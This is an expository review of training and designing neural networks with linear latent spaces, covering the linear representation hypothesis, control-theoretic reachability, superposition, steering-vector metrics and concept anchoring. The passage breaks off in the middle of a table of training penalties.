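# Training and designing neural networks to have linear latent spaces, and what this does for control

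## What can be made linear, and what control means

A latent space is the space of internal vectors that a neural network computes from its inputs. The network takes in a photograph, a sentence or the position of a robot arm as numbers, turns them into other lists of numbers, called latent vectors, and turns the last of these into an output such as a label, a next word or a redrawn picture. People can change what a network does by retraining it, changing its input or editing its latent vectors while it runs. The effects of such edits are easiest to predict in a linear space, loosely one where the same step has the same effect wherever it starts. Ordinary training often produces some linearity. Researchers have tried to produce more by adding terms to the training objective or restricting the network's design, hoping to make models easier to steer and to plan with.

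### From an input to a latent vector

A network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of adjustable numbers, the weights, and then usually applies a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The part of a network that turns an input into a latent vector, or code, is the encoder, and the part that turns a code into an output is the decoder. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, study about the smallest network that has both:

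h = Wx (encoder)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) (decoder)

Here x is a list of n features of the input, h is a shorter list of m numbers, Wᵀ is the matrix W with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of offsets. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the loss L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², which is the squared error on each feature times that feature's importance Iᵢ, added up over features and examples.

A regulariser is a term R added to the task loss L to encourage a property that the task does not require. Training then minimises L + λR, where λ sets how much the property counts relative to task error. If R measures how far the codes depart from some linear pattern, training pushes them towards that pattern.

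Transformers such as GPT-3 keep one running vector for each token (a word or a piece of one), which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). This vector is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back through another, and whatever it adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. Later layers therefore process a vector added by an engineer in the same way as a layer's output, which makes the residual stream a convenient place to intervene. However, those layers are still nonlinear, so a simple edit at one layer can have complicated effects on the network's final output.

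### The linear representation hypothesis

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent many high-level concepts as directions in latent space. The idea goes back to word vectors. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) trained a network to predict the next word in 320 million words of broadcast news. The network learned a vector for each word, and pairs of words in the same relationship differed by roughly the same vector. For example, "apple" minus "apples" was close to "car" minus "cars". Analogy questions can therefore be answered with arithmetic. For "man is to king as woman is to…", the answer is the word whose vector has the smallest angle to king − man + woman (the highest cosine similarity), which is "queen".

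Their best vectors answered 39.6% of 8,000 grammatical analogy questions correctly, while guessing would get a small fraction of a percent. Nobody had trained the network for analogies, so this regularity was a by-product. It was also uneven, with scores of 62% for verbs and 24% for adjectives. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one.

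*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the standard formal version of the hypothesis. A language model turns a context x into a vector λ(x) and has a vector γ(y) for each possible next word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)). Park and colleagues define a concept as anything that can be changed in isolation, such as the sex of the person a text is about. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Male-to-female and English-to-French are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because neither can vary independently of the other.

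Earlier work had used "linear representation" in at least three senses: word pairs that share an offset, a concept that a linear formula can read off, and a concept that an added vector can change. Park and colleagues show how the three connect. Dividing one word's probability by another's and taking the logarithm gives

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

If every male–female word pair differs along one shared direction, then that direction also gives the coefficients for reading the concept from any context. Adding a vector v to λ(x) changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by v · (γ(queen) − γ(king)). To shift the male–female concept without changing any separable concept, v should have a positive dot product with the male–female direction and a dot product of zero with the direction of every separable concept.

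The vector used to read a concept generally differs from the vector used to change it. The two coincide only under the right inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles in the space. Training does not determine this inner product, because any invertible matrix can transform the word vectors without changing the predictions, as long as the context vectors are transformed to compensate. Park and colleagues choose an inner product that makes separable concepts perpendicular and estimate it from the covariance of the word vectors. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, they found a shared direction for 26 of the 27 concepts they tested; the exception was the relation of a thing to its part. When they added the male-to-female vector to the context "Long live the", the top prediction changed from "king" to "queen", and at the highest strength "king" dropped out of the top five. The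 odds of "King" against "king", which differ only in capitalization, hardly changed.

How widely the theory applies is still disputed. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the same right angles where the theory gives no reason to expect them. Random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so perpendicularity is weak evidence of meaningful structure. The theorems cover only the last layer, which is a more serious limit for control because experiments find the clearest linear structure and the most effective steering in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

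They also point out that the hypothesis has a strong form, in which all features are directions, and a weak form, in which some are. The strong form is false, since some language models place the days of the week on a circle, and the weak form is almost impossible to refute. They therefore propose stating each claim for one model, layer, concept and dataset. The choice of concept alone can decide the result. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers reached 62–75% accuracy when trained to detect black and white pieces, but 99% when trained to detect "mine" and "yours". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of claims. Lee and colleagues also distinguish whether a concept is linearly readable from whether the network uses that representation to produce its output. A classifier is enough to show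 the first, but steering depends on the second, which only an intervention can show.

### Four things that can be linear

In papers on "linear latent spaces", "linear" may describe a concept, the map from code to output, the path that a latent state follows over time, or the rule that produces that path.

A concept is linear when some vector, its concept direction, raises it from any starting point. A map g is linear when it satisfies homogeneity, g(cz) = c·g(z), and additivity, g(z + z′) = g(z) + g(z′). A path is linear when its successive steps point the same way. Its straightness is the cosine similarity between one step and the next, and 1 means a straight line. A rule of change is linear when the next state is a matrix times the present state plus another matrix times the action:

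z(t+1) = A z(t) + B u(t).

A two-dimensional code z = (z₁, z₂) is enough to show that these properties can hold separately. If the decoder draws a dot at the point z on a screen, the map is linear, but the concept "far from the centre" has no direction, because a step to the right moves some dots outwards and others inwards. If the decoder instead outputs a brightness equal to z₁³, every step along (1, 0) increases the brightness, so that concept has a direction. But doubling the code makes the output eight times as bright, so homogeneity fails. Homogeneity can also hold without additivity. If the output is the larger of z₁ and z₂, doubling the code doubles the output, but the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) each give 1, and their sum also gives 1 rather than 2.

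A state can follow a linear rule without moving in a straight line, and vice versa. Suppose the state makes a quarter turn around the origin at each tick. The matrix A with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) does this exactly, so the rule is linear. But the state goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) to (−1, 0), so each step is at right angles to the one before, and straightness is 0. Now suppose that z₂ stays at zero while z₁ grows by its own square at each tick. Starting from 1, z₁ goes to 2, 6 and then 42, and the path is perfectly straight. The rule is not linear, because doubling the starting value from 1 to 2 changes the next value from 2 to 6, where a linear rule would give 4.

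### Two meanings of control

In work on language models, control usually means steering the model by editing its latent vectors while it runs. Steering succeeds when it changes the model's behaviour as intended with few side effects. The basic edit replaces a latent vector h with h + αv, where v is a concept direction and α is the strength of the edit. Steerability is the amount of intended change per unit of α.

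*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) computes v by averaging the residual-stream vectors over texts that have the wanted property, then subtracting the average over a sample of ordinary training text. The subtraction matters because latent vectors tend to cluster around a point well away from zero, and that common offset carries no information about the property. When steered with a vector computed from fantasy stories, LLaMA-2 continued a story about a boy kicking a football by introducing a magical fairy in the garden. In another test, vectors were used to make GPT-J carry out six small tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Average accuracy was 45.7% with the subtraction and 29.2% without it.

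Side effects depended on the texts used to make the vector. In the smallest GPT-2 model, a vector from "loving" texts made replies to toxic comments less toxic and more cheerful. A vector from merely non-toxic texts reduced toxicity with little change in sentiment.

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with machines and feedback, has an older and stricter meaning. It starts from the linear rule of change above and takes control to mean that some sequence of actions can bring the system to any wanted state. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, call this reachability. Applying the rule k times gives

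z(k) = Aᵏz(0) + Aᵏ⁻¹B u(0) + … + AB u(k−2) + B u(k−1).

The first term is where the system would drift with no action at all. The rest is a combination of the columns of B, AB, A²B and so on, with the actions as free coefficients. The system can therefore reach every state in n dimensions exactly when those columns span the whole space:

rank (B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B) = n.

The list can stop at Aⁿ⁻¹B because, by the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, every higher power of A is a linear combination of I, A, …, Aⁿ⁻¹. So if the system can reach a state from rest, it can do so in n steps.

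Lecture notes from McGill University give an example that passes the rank test. Let A have rows (0, 1) and (1, 1), and let B = (0, 1), so the action directly changes only the second coordinate. Then AB = (1, 1), which is not a multiple of B, so the rank is 2. From the state (1, 1), the actions u(0) = a − 2 and u(1) = b − a − 1 lead to any target (a, b) in two steps. Planning here means solving two equations, and this simplicity is much of the appeal of linear dynamics for a world model (a network that predicts how its latent state will change after an action).

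In an example from Dahleh and colleagues where reachability fails, A is the identity matrix, which leaves the state as it was, and B = (1, 1). Each action adds the same amount to both coordinates, and AB equals B, so the rank is 1. From (0, 0) the system can reach (5, 5) but never (1, 0). If A has 3s on its diagonal instead of 1s, the gap between the two coordinates triples at every step and no action can change it. Both systems are exactly linear. Linearity makes reachability easy to check, but a system can reach every state only if its actions push the state in enough directions.

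The condition also assumes that actions can be any size, but a real motor has limits. A related property, controllability, requires only that every state can be brought to zero. *Controllability and Observability of LTI Systems* (Żak, 2010) gives an example of a system that cannot reach every state but goes to zero in two steps with no action. When A is invertible, the two properties are the same.

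### More concepts than dimensions

Reachability guarantees that actions can set every coordinate of the state. But steering is meant to change concepts, and a network may represent more concepts than its latent space has dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

Exact independence is then impossible. For example, suppose we read three concepts from a two-dimensional code, using linear formulas with coefficient vectors w₁, w₂ and w₃. Because these vectors lie in a plane, one of them, say w₃, is a linear combination of the other two. Any edit v that leaves the first two concepts unchanged satisfies w₁ · v = 0 and w₂ · v = 0, so w₃ · v = 0 and the third concept doesn't change either. Using a different inner product doesn't change this result.

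A network can still work despite the overlap. If the three directions are 120 degrees apart, adding one unit along the first raises the first reading by 1 and lowers the other two by ½. When only the first concept is present, a ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and all three readings are correct. When the first and second are both present at strength 1, each reads ½ instead of 1. Overlap therefore causes little error when concepts rarely occur together, and the 2022 experiments of Elhage and colleagues fit this. They trained their small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active together, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When most features were zero in most examples, it stored extra ones along overlapping directions.

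In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a steering vector can work on one prompt and fail on the next because concepts overlap. They split the vector into a part that points from the present output towards a fluent output with the wanted concept, and a part perpendicular to that. They can estimate the size of the perpendicular part for a given prompt. Whether that part helps or hinders steering depends on the mix of concepts in the prompt, which cannot be determined from the same measurements. From tests on 100 concepts and several models, they conclude that the irregularity comes from the geometry and not from badly estimated vectors.

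The counting argument alone does not settle that, because it proves only that some overlap must exist once concepts outnumber dimensions, not that the overlap is large. Residual streams have from hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear formula must recover each one. Small overlaps between many pairs of concepts might together cause the failures that Gao and colleagues see, or poor vectors might cause a good part of them.

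### Finding linearity, rewarding it or building it in

The easiest way to get linear structure for control is to train the network as usual and look for directions afterwards, as Mikolov, Park and Jorgensen each did with their colleagues. This works on existing models and usually finds some linear structure. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* shows, in a simplified model of language, that next-word prediction and the solutions gradient descent (the usual training procedure) tends to find together favour linear representations of concepts. Any method that adds linearity should therefore be compared with ordinary training, and has to improve on it to be worth using.

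A regulariser can encourage any of the four kinds of linearity during training, but it doesn't guarantee them. The network may satisfy the penalty only partly, or only on data like the training data, and λ determines how much task performance it loses. The remaining option is an architectural inductive bias, a property that follows from how the network is built. A decoder that consists of one matrix is additive and homogeneous for every input, however it is trained. Such a guarantee can limit how many features a network stores. Without the ReLU in its decoder, the small network of Elhage and colleagues is linear from end to end, and it never stores more features than it has dimensions.

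## Measuring linear structure and what it says about steering

To test whether a regulariser makes a network easier to steer, researchers need to take the same measurements on that network and on a control trained identically but without the regulariser. These measurements can be behavioural, such as how much editing the latent vectors changes the output, or geometric, such as how close a concept is to being a single direction. Geometry is easier to measure, and a regulariser can optimise it directly, so researchers need to know how well it predicts behaviour.

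### Steerability as a slope

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, introduced the usual measure of steerability. They use multiple-choice questions on which one answer shows a behaviour and the other does not. In a dataset about short-sightedness, for example, the model can choose 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. Each question goes through the model twice, once with each answer filled in, and yields two latent vectors, hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻. The steering vector v is the average difference:

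dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻,  v = (1/n) Σ dᵢ.

They then add αv to the latent vectors for new questions, at seven strengths α from −1.5 to 1.5, and record

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻).

Here y⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour, y⁻ is the other answer, and a logit is the score the network gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. Steerability is the slope of the straight line that best fits the average m against α. If m averages −1, 0.5 and 2 when α is −1, 0 and 1, the slope is 1.5, and each unit increase in α multiplies the odds of y⁺ over y⁻ by e^1.5, or about 4.5.

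An average slope can hide failures. If the slope is 3 for half the questions and −1 for the other half, the average is 1, yet steering has the opposite of the intended effect on half the questions. Tan and colleagues found something close to this on several of their 40 datasets, where nearly half the inputs were "anti-steerable", meaning that the edit pushed the model away from the intended answer. Part of the variation was unrelated to the behaviour. Models were easier to steer towards "A" than "B" on some datasets and the reverse on others, even though the researchers had balanced the letters when building the vectors. The same datasets tended to be steerable in both Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, which suggests that steerability depends more on the concept and its examples than on the model.

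The slope can also mislead when comparing two networks, because it measures steering strength in multiples of v, and a longer v gives a bigger push at the same α. A regulariser that only stretched the latent space could therefore change the slope without improving control. Scaling v to a fixed fraction of the typical length of h in each network removes most of this problem. The share of anti-steerable inputs is also worth reporting beside the slope.

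### Separation and alignment

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for statistics that predict steerability from the latent vectors alone. Two did best, a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) and the mean alignment of the example pairs with the steering vector:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

mean alignment = (1/n) Σ (v · dᵢ) / (‖v‖ ‖dᵢ‖)

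Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ are the covariance matrices of the vectors with and without the concept. The trace Tr sums the variances over all dimensions, so the ratio compares the squared distance between the two group averages with the scatter within the groups. Mean alignment is the average cosine similarity between v and the individual differences.

Suppose three pairs in a two-dimensional space differ by (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1). The average difference is v = (2, 0), its cosines with the three differences are 1, 0.89 and 0.89, and the mean alignment is about 0.93. One vector describes all three pairs well. If the differences are instead (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, 0), then v = (⅓, ⅔), the cosines are 0.45, 0.89 and −0.45, and the mean alignment is about 0.30. Adding this v moves the third example partly the wrong way, as happens with an anti-steerable input. The differences also partly cancel, so v has a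 length of only 0.75, while their average length is 1.67.

The two statistics can disagree. Take two groups whose averages are 2 apart, each with a total variance of 1, so that the SNR is 4/2 = 2. If the texts also vary in topic, and this adds a variance of 50 to each group in other dimensions, the SNR drops to 4/102, or about 0.04. Mean alignment stays where it was, provided that both members of a pair share a topic, because the subtraction removes whatever they share. A related statistic, the discriminability index d′, avoids the problem by projecting every vector onto the line through the two group averages and ignoring the rest:

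d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(var⁺ + var⁻)).

### How well geometry predicts steering

Bhattarai and Alhanai tested six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 38 datasets covering personality traits, truthfulness and safety. They built the steering vectors and computed the statistics on one half of each dataset, then measured steerability on the other half. Each data point was one dataset at one layer of one model. Across all the data points, the correlation between SNR and steerability was 0.76, so SNR accounts for about 58% of the variance in steerability.

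They also tried two more elaborate statistics, manifold capacity and intrinsic dimension, but neither beat the simple ratio. Manifold capacity is high when a flat boundary can still divide the two groups after projection onto a few random dimensions. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the pair differences fill.

| Statistic | Correlation with steerability, range over six models | Same, controlling for dataset | Correlation with finding the true direction, synthetic data |
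|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Mean alignment | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | −0.42 |

Some of this correlation may be an artifact of the length of v. A longer v raises the numerator of the SNR, and it also raises the slope because the edit is a multiple of v. On the personality datasets, the researchers checked the numerator and denominator separately, and the full ratio predicted steerability better than either part in five of the six models. So length doesn't explain all of the correlation, but a test with steering vectors of equal length would be cleaner. The rank correlation also falls to 0.56 when the dataset is held constant, so the SNR is a weaker guide to the order of the layers for a single concept than the overall correlation suggests.

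The last column of the table comes from an experiment on artificial data, which Bhattarai and Alhanai designed to find out what the SNR detects. They generated vectors of the form

x = a·v₀ + Σ bᵢvᵢ,

where v₀ is the direction of the target concept and the other vᵢ are background features. The target's strength a was higher on average in one group than in the other. The spaces had 512 to 5,120 dimensions and held up to 100 times as many features as dimensions, with 20 to 120 background features active at once. Because the researchers had chosen v₀ themselves, they could check how close the average difference v came to it. The SNR tracked this closeness almost perfectly. It had a weak relation to the number of active features (−0.33) and none to how far the features overlapped. On this evidence a high ratio means that averaging has found the right direction, and crowding in the latent space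 matters much less.

That conclusion is limited because the experiment contains no model to steer. It links separation to finding a direction, but doesn't test whether the direction would have any effect. The setup also favours a strong correlation, because a wider gap between the groups raises both the SNR and the accuracy of v. Bhattarai and Alhanai describe their results as correlative, not causal, and allow that an unknown third factor could produce both separation and steerability. Rewarding separation in training might therefore raise the SNR without changing steering.

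### Better prompts do not rescue a poorly represented concept

In one case, alignment has already risen without improving steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied 36 multiple-choice datasets of the same kind in Llama-2-7B, using 250 pairs to build each vector and 500 questions to test it. With the standard prompts, the results agree with those of Bhattarai and Alhanai: concepts with higher mean alignment and higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. The lengths of the differences dᵢ, relative to their average, varied by about the same amount for steerable and unsteerable concepts. The unsteerable concepts were therefore hard to steer because their differences pointed in different directions, which changing the steering strength cannot fix.

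Braun then tried to get better vectors by changing the prompts. The seven prompt types varied in whether they included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, and a filled-in answer. Instructions and examples made the pair differences much more consistent with each other. With an instruction and no filled-in answer, the vector from just ten pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from the full set for most datasets. But no prompt type steered consistently better than the others, and between 29% and 43% of test inputs moved the wrong way, depending on the type. The prompt types produced quite different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but datasets that were hard to steer with one type were mostly hard to steer with all of them.

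The rise in alignment was probably an artefact of the instructions. When every positive example contains the same request, the differences all include the model's response to that request, so they can align whether or not the model has a single direction for the behaviour. Comparing alignment between two networks therefore requires identical prompts.

Braun concludes that the obstacle is how the model represents the behaviour, which suggests changing how the model is trained. Prompts only sample the representation a trained model already has. If seven ways of sampling it all lead to similar failures, the remaining options are a more flexible edit, such as one that follows a curve, or training a model to represent the concept differently. The evidence is not conclusive, because it comes from one fairly old model and every test question used the format of the standard prompts, which may have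 favoured the standard vectors. Braun also notes that proving a causal link would require experiments that shape a model's representations during training, and considers these infeasible for now because nobody can identify or control the true representation of a behaviour. A regulariser that ties a concept to a chosen direction partly avoids this difficulty, because researchers then know which direction is supposed to represent the concept.

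### Steerability changes during training

If training determines how well a concept fits one direction, steerability should change during training. She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, tested this on Crystal, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout its training. For each checkpoint and each of six emotions, they collected latent vectors for pairs of short scenarios, only one of which fitted the emotion. Their steering vector was the direction in which the differences within pairs varied most (the first principal component), and they added it at ten layers near the output. ChatGPT then rated how strongly the replies expressed the emotion, on a scale where the finished chat model's steered reply counted as 10.

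Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply. The geometry changed at about the same time. The anger vector looked like noise before 48% of training, and after 68% it closely matched the latent vectors of angry scenarios in the upper layers. Fear also became steerable early, while sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later and responded more weakly. The model could write angry text when prompted well before the steering vector worked, so a model can express a concept without having a direction for it.

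The figure of 68% needs some care because She and colleagues fine-tuned every checkpoint on a small set of dialogues before steering it. They needed to do this because the untuned model did not hold a conversation. When given an insult, it replied by announcing a New Zealand band's new album. The figure therefore describes fine-tuned checkpoints, and an early checkpoint might have contained a usable direction that the fine-tuning failed to connect to the model's replies. The researchers also used the same steering strength at every checkpoint, although the typical length of latent vectors can change during training. Finally, they relied on ratings by another language model, which give only a rough estimate of when a sudden change happened.

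A second test used accuracy instead of such ratings. For four sets of multiple-choice reasoning questions, the researchers built vectors from the difference between correct and incorrect answers and measured accuracy with and without them. The vectors lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at late ones, though on two of the four sets the improvement came only at the last checkpoint. Both tests suggest that ordinary training alone makes some concepts more steerable. Comparisons between a regularised network and its control should therefore use the same point in training, because otherwise the one that trained longer may look better for that reason alone.

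### Why ordinary training makes concepts linear

Elhage and colleagues give a simple reason to expect concept directions in any network. A layer starts with a matrix multiplication, so a single dot product is enough to read a concept that lies along a direction. A network can also store a concept in a more complicated form, but it then needs extra layers to read it.

Next-word prediction adds a more specific pressure, which *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* works out for a simplified language where each word is a combination of yes-or-no concepts. As before, λ(x) is the vector for a context and γ(y) the vector for a word, and the log-odds of two words equal λ(x) · (γ(y) − γ(y′)). Consider a context that leaves a person's sex open. If sex is independent of the other concepts, the odds of the male word over the female one are the same for "king" and "queen"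 as for "man" and "woman". A model that has learned these odds must satisfy

λ(x) · (γ(king) − γ(queen)) = λ(x) · (γ(man) − γ(woman))

for every such context. Two vectors with the same dot product against every λ(x) in a set can differ only at right angles to all of them. Within the space that these contexts span, then, the two word differences are identical, and this shared difference is the concept direction.

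Real language breaks the assumption, since the ratio of kings to queens in text is not the ratio of men to women. But gradient descent pushes the same way without it. Now take contexts that settle the sex. After a context that calls for a woman, "king" should have a probability of zero, and the model can approach zero only by making a dot product larger and larger. With v for the difference between the two words, and w₁ and w₀ for contexts that call for one sex or the other, the relevant part of the loss is

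L = exp(−w₁ · v) + exp(w₀ · v).

No finite v minimises this. Gradient descent keeps lengthening v and turns it towards the direction that keeps both contexts as far as possible on their correct sides. Every pair of words that differs only in sex has the same w₁ and w₀, so all the differences turn towards the same direction, and their starting points matter less as they grow. If the context vectors are trained at the same time, from a suitable starting point, their difference also lines up with v, so the same direction can be used to read the concept and to change it.

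In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between difference vectors for the same concept was between 0.97 and 1.00. In LLaMA-2, the researchers found only partial alignment. For example, differences between French and Spanish sentences lined up better with the corresponding word differences than with unrelated ones, but far from perfectly. The proofs cover a simplified part of the training problem and, like those of Park and colleagues, only the last layer.

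The simulations had as many dimensions as concepts, but a real model has too few to keep everything. *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) studies which directions are kept in that case. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for next-word prediction, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. When information has to pass through a space with few dimensions, this loss favours directions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction. In the simplest case, where the candidate directions are at right angles, each one's priority is its commonness multiplied by its usefulness. In general, the theory picks out a whole subspace, which need not contain a separate direction for any concept that people have a name for. The directions it predicts were the easiest to read linearly in artificial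 data, small trained transformers and pretrained language models. In the controlled settings, they were also the most effective and selective for steering.

This would explain why ordinary training gives good directions for some concepts and poor ones for others. It also suggests that a regulariser would help most with concepts that matter to the people steering the model but are rare in its training text or do little to predict the next word. It is uncertain how far the theory accounts for large models. Lee and colleagues still list why only some features become linear as an open problem. One possible explanation they mention is how often things occur together in the training data, but nobody has shown that this is the cause.

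### What a linear probe shows

The most common test for a concept direction is a linear probe, a classifier that computes

P(concept | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

and learns w and b from labelled latent vectors. High accuracy shows that the concept is present in a form that one dot product can read. Even this holds only if the researchers test the probe on new examples. In a space of d dimensions, a flat boundary can divide almost any d + 1 points in any way whatever, including at random. Braun found that probes separated the two groups with little overlap even for the hard-to-steer concepts, but these probes had 1,000 training vectors in 4,096 dimensions, and Braun measured the overlap on those same vectors. Nearly perfect separation was guaranteed.

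A probe that passes a fair test may still give a useless direction for steering. Suppose two coordinates of the latent vector both average +1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent. The first has a standard deviation of 1 around these averages, and the second has a standard deviation of 0.1. The rest of the network uses only the first. The best probe gives the second coordinate 100 times the weight of the first because it is less noisy. A step of length 2 along the probe direction therefore moves the first coordinate by only 0.02, and the output hardly changes. The difference between the group averages is (2, 2), and adding that moves the first coordinate by 2. This is one reason to use the difference between averages for steering and keep probes for detection.

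The same gap appears in language models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites latent vectors as sums of a few features from a large dictionary, to break down a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones. Removing the features closest to the probe's direction seldom changed the model's answers. Removing features chosen by both closeness and activity changed them in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), probes could detect when a model was about to fail on medical questions, but the probe's confidence on a question did not correlate with the effect of steering on it (r = −0.002). About 88% of the signal that marked the failures was shared with computation the task needed, and erasing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

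The logit lens applies the network's own output matrix to the latent vectors of an earlier layer, which takes less compute than training a probe. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, measured how often the logit lens gives the right next token, using the best layer for each of 24 families of simple two-answer questions. This score predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small nonlinear network could recover the right answers to five kinds of question more than 70% of the time, but the logit lens recovered none, and steering, which worked only in late layers, had no effect.

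Other researchers have had their best results in middle layers, probably because they tested different kinds of concepts. Billa's main tests concern facts that appear in the next word, whereas a trait such as refusal shapes a whole reply. In a separate test of refusal, Billa also found the concept cleanly separated at the middle layer. The method applies less widely than its correlations suggest. Across five families of questions with different formats, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. A low score also doesn't prove that a concept is nonlinear at that layer, since the concept may lie along a direction that the output matrix doesn't use.

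Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give a more general account of why a readable direction can fail. For a small edit v, the change in the total probability of the tokens that express a concept is approximately

σₚ(Jv) × σₚ(r) × corrₚ(r, Jv).

J is the matrix that converts a small change in the latent vector into changes in the output logits, and r is a list with a 1 for every token that expresses the concept and a 0 for the rest. The standard deviations σₚ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The factor σₚ(Jv), called capacity, measures how much the edit changes the output. The correlation measures whether the change favours the tokens that express the concept. When it is negative, the edit suppresses the concept.

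The middle factor, responsiveness, does not depend on v. If the concept's tokens have a total probability of q, responsiveness equals √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is one half and about 0.03 when q is one in a thousand. An edit that works well when the concept is already fairly likely may therefore do almost nothing when it is very unlikely. The steerability slope does not show this because it uses log-odds. Raising a token's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand adds 4.6 to its log-odds but makes no visible difference to the text. In four models, as long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens already in the top 2.5%. Training the model to be more linear would not remove this limit, which comes from the model's predictions and not from how it stores the concept.

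Training might change capacity. Shafran and Geva found that the output was sensitive to only about 23 to 47 directions at a time, around 1% of the dimensions, and that these directions varied with the context. Steering vectors computed from average differences had 26% more capacity than probe directions. Restricting probes to high-capacity directions improved steering by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and reduced detection accuracy by only 3%. A regulariser that rewards readability alone could easily place a concept outside those directions, where a probe would detect it but it would not affect the rest of the network.

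## Tying chosen concepts to fixed directions during training

Researchers can choose a direction for a concept before training starts and use a regulariser to pull representations of the concept's examples towards it, rather than searching for a direction in the finished network. They can then test whether editing along that direction changes the concept and little else.

Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced concept whitening, an early method for giving concepts their own axes, in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020). It replaces batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales each coordinate of the latent vector separately. The new layer first whitens the vectors by subtracting their mean and multiplying by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is their covariance matrix, so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. It then rotates the space so that examples of each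 chosen concept score highly on that concept's axis. The method needs representative examples of every concept, and it is meant to let people see what a layer has learned without making the network less accurate.

In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) want to edit concepts as well as read them, and they use far fewer labels. Their method fixes a few concepts in place and lets the rest of the latent space organise itself. They do this during training partly because earlier research suggests that a network's structure forms early and is hard to change afterwards. In a follow-up post, *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, Fraser adds that no one can prove that a search after training has found every copy of a concept. If a network stores the concept along several directions, removing the known ones may leave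 others working.

### The sphere and the penalties

The test network is a small autoencoder, which encodes a colour and then tries to reproduce it. Its input is three numbers between 0 and 1, for red, green and blue. The encoder turns them into a code z of four or five numbers and divides the code by its own length:

ẑ = z / ‖z‖.

The decoder sees only ẑ. The training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a weighted sum of penalties on ẑ, where v is a chosen unit vector and D is a chosen set of dimensions:

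| Penalty | Formula | Examples it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | average of (ẑᵢ · ẑⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over pairs in a batch | all |
| Anchor | 1 − ẑ · v | labelled |
| Subspace | sum of squared coordinates outside D | labelled |
| Anti-anchor | max(0, ẑ · v) | all |
| Anti-subspace | sum of squared coordinates inside D | all |

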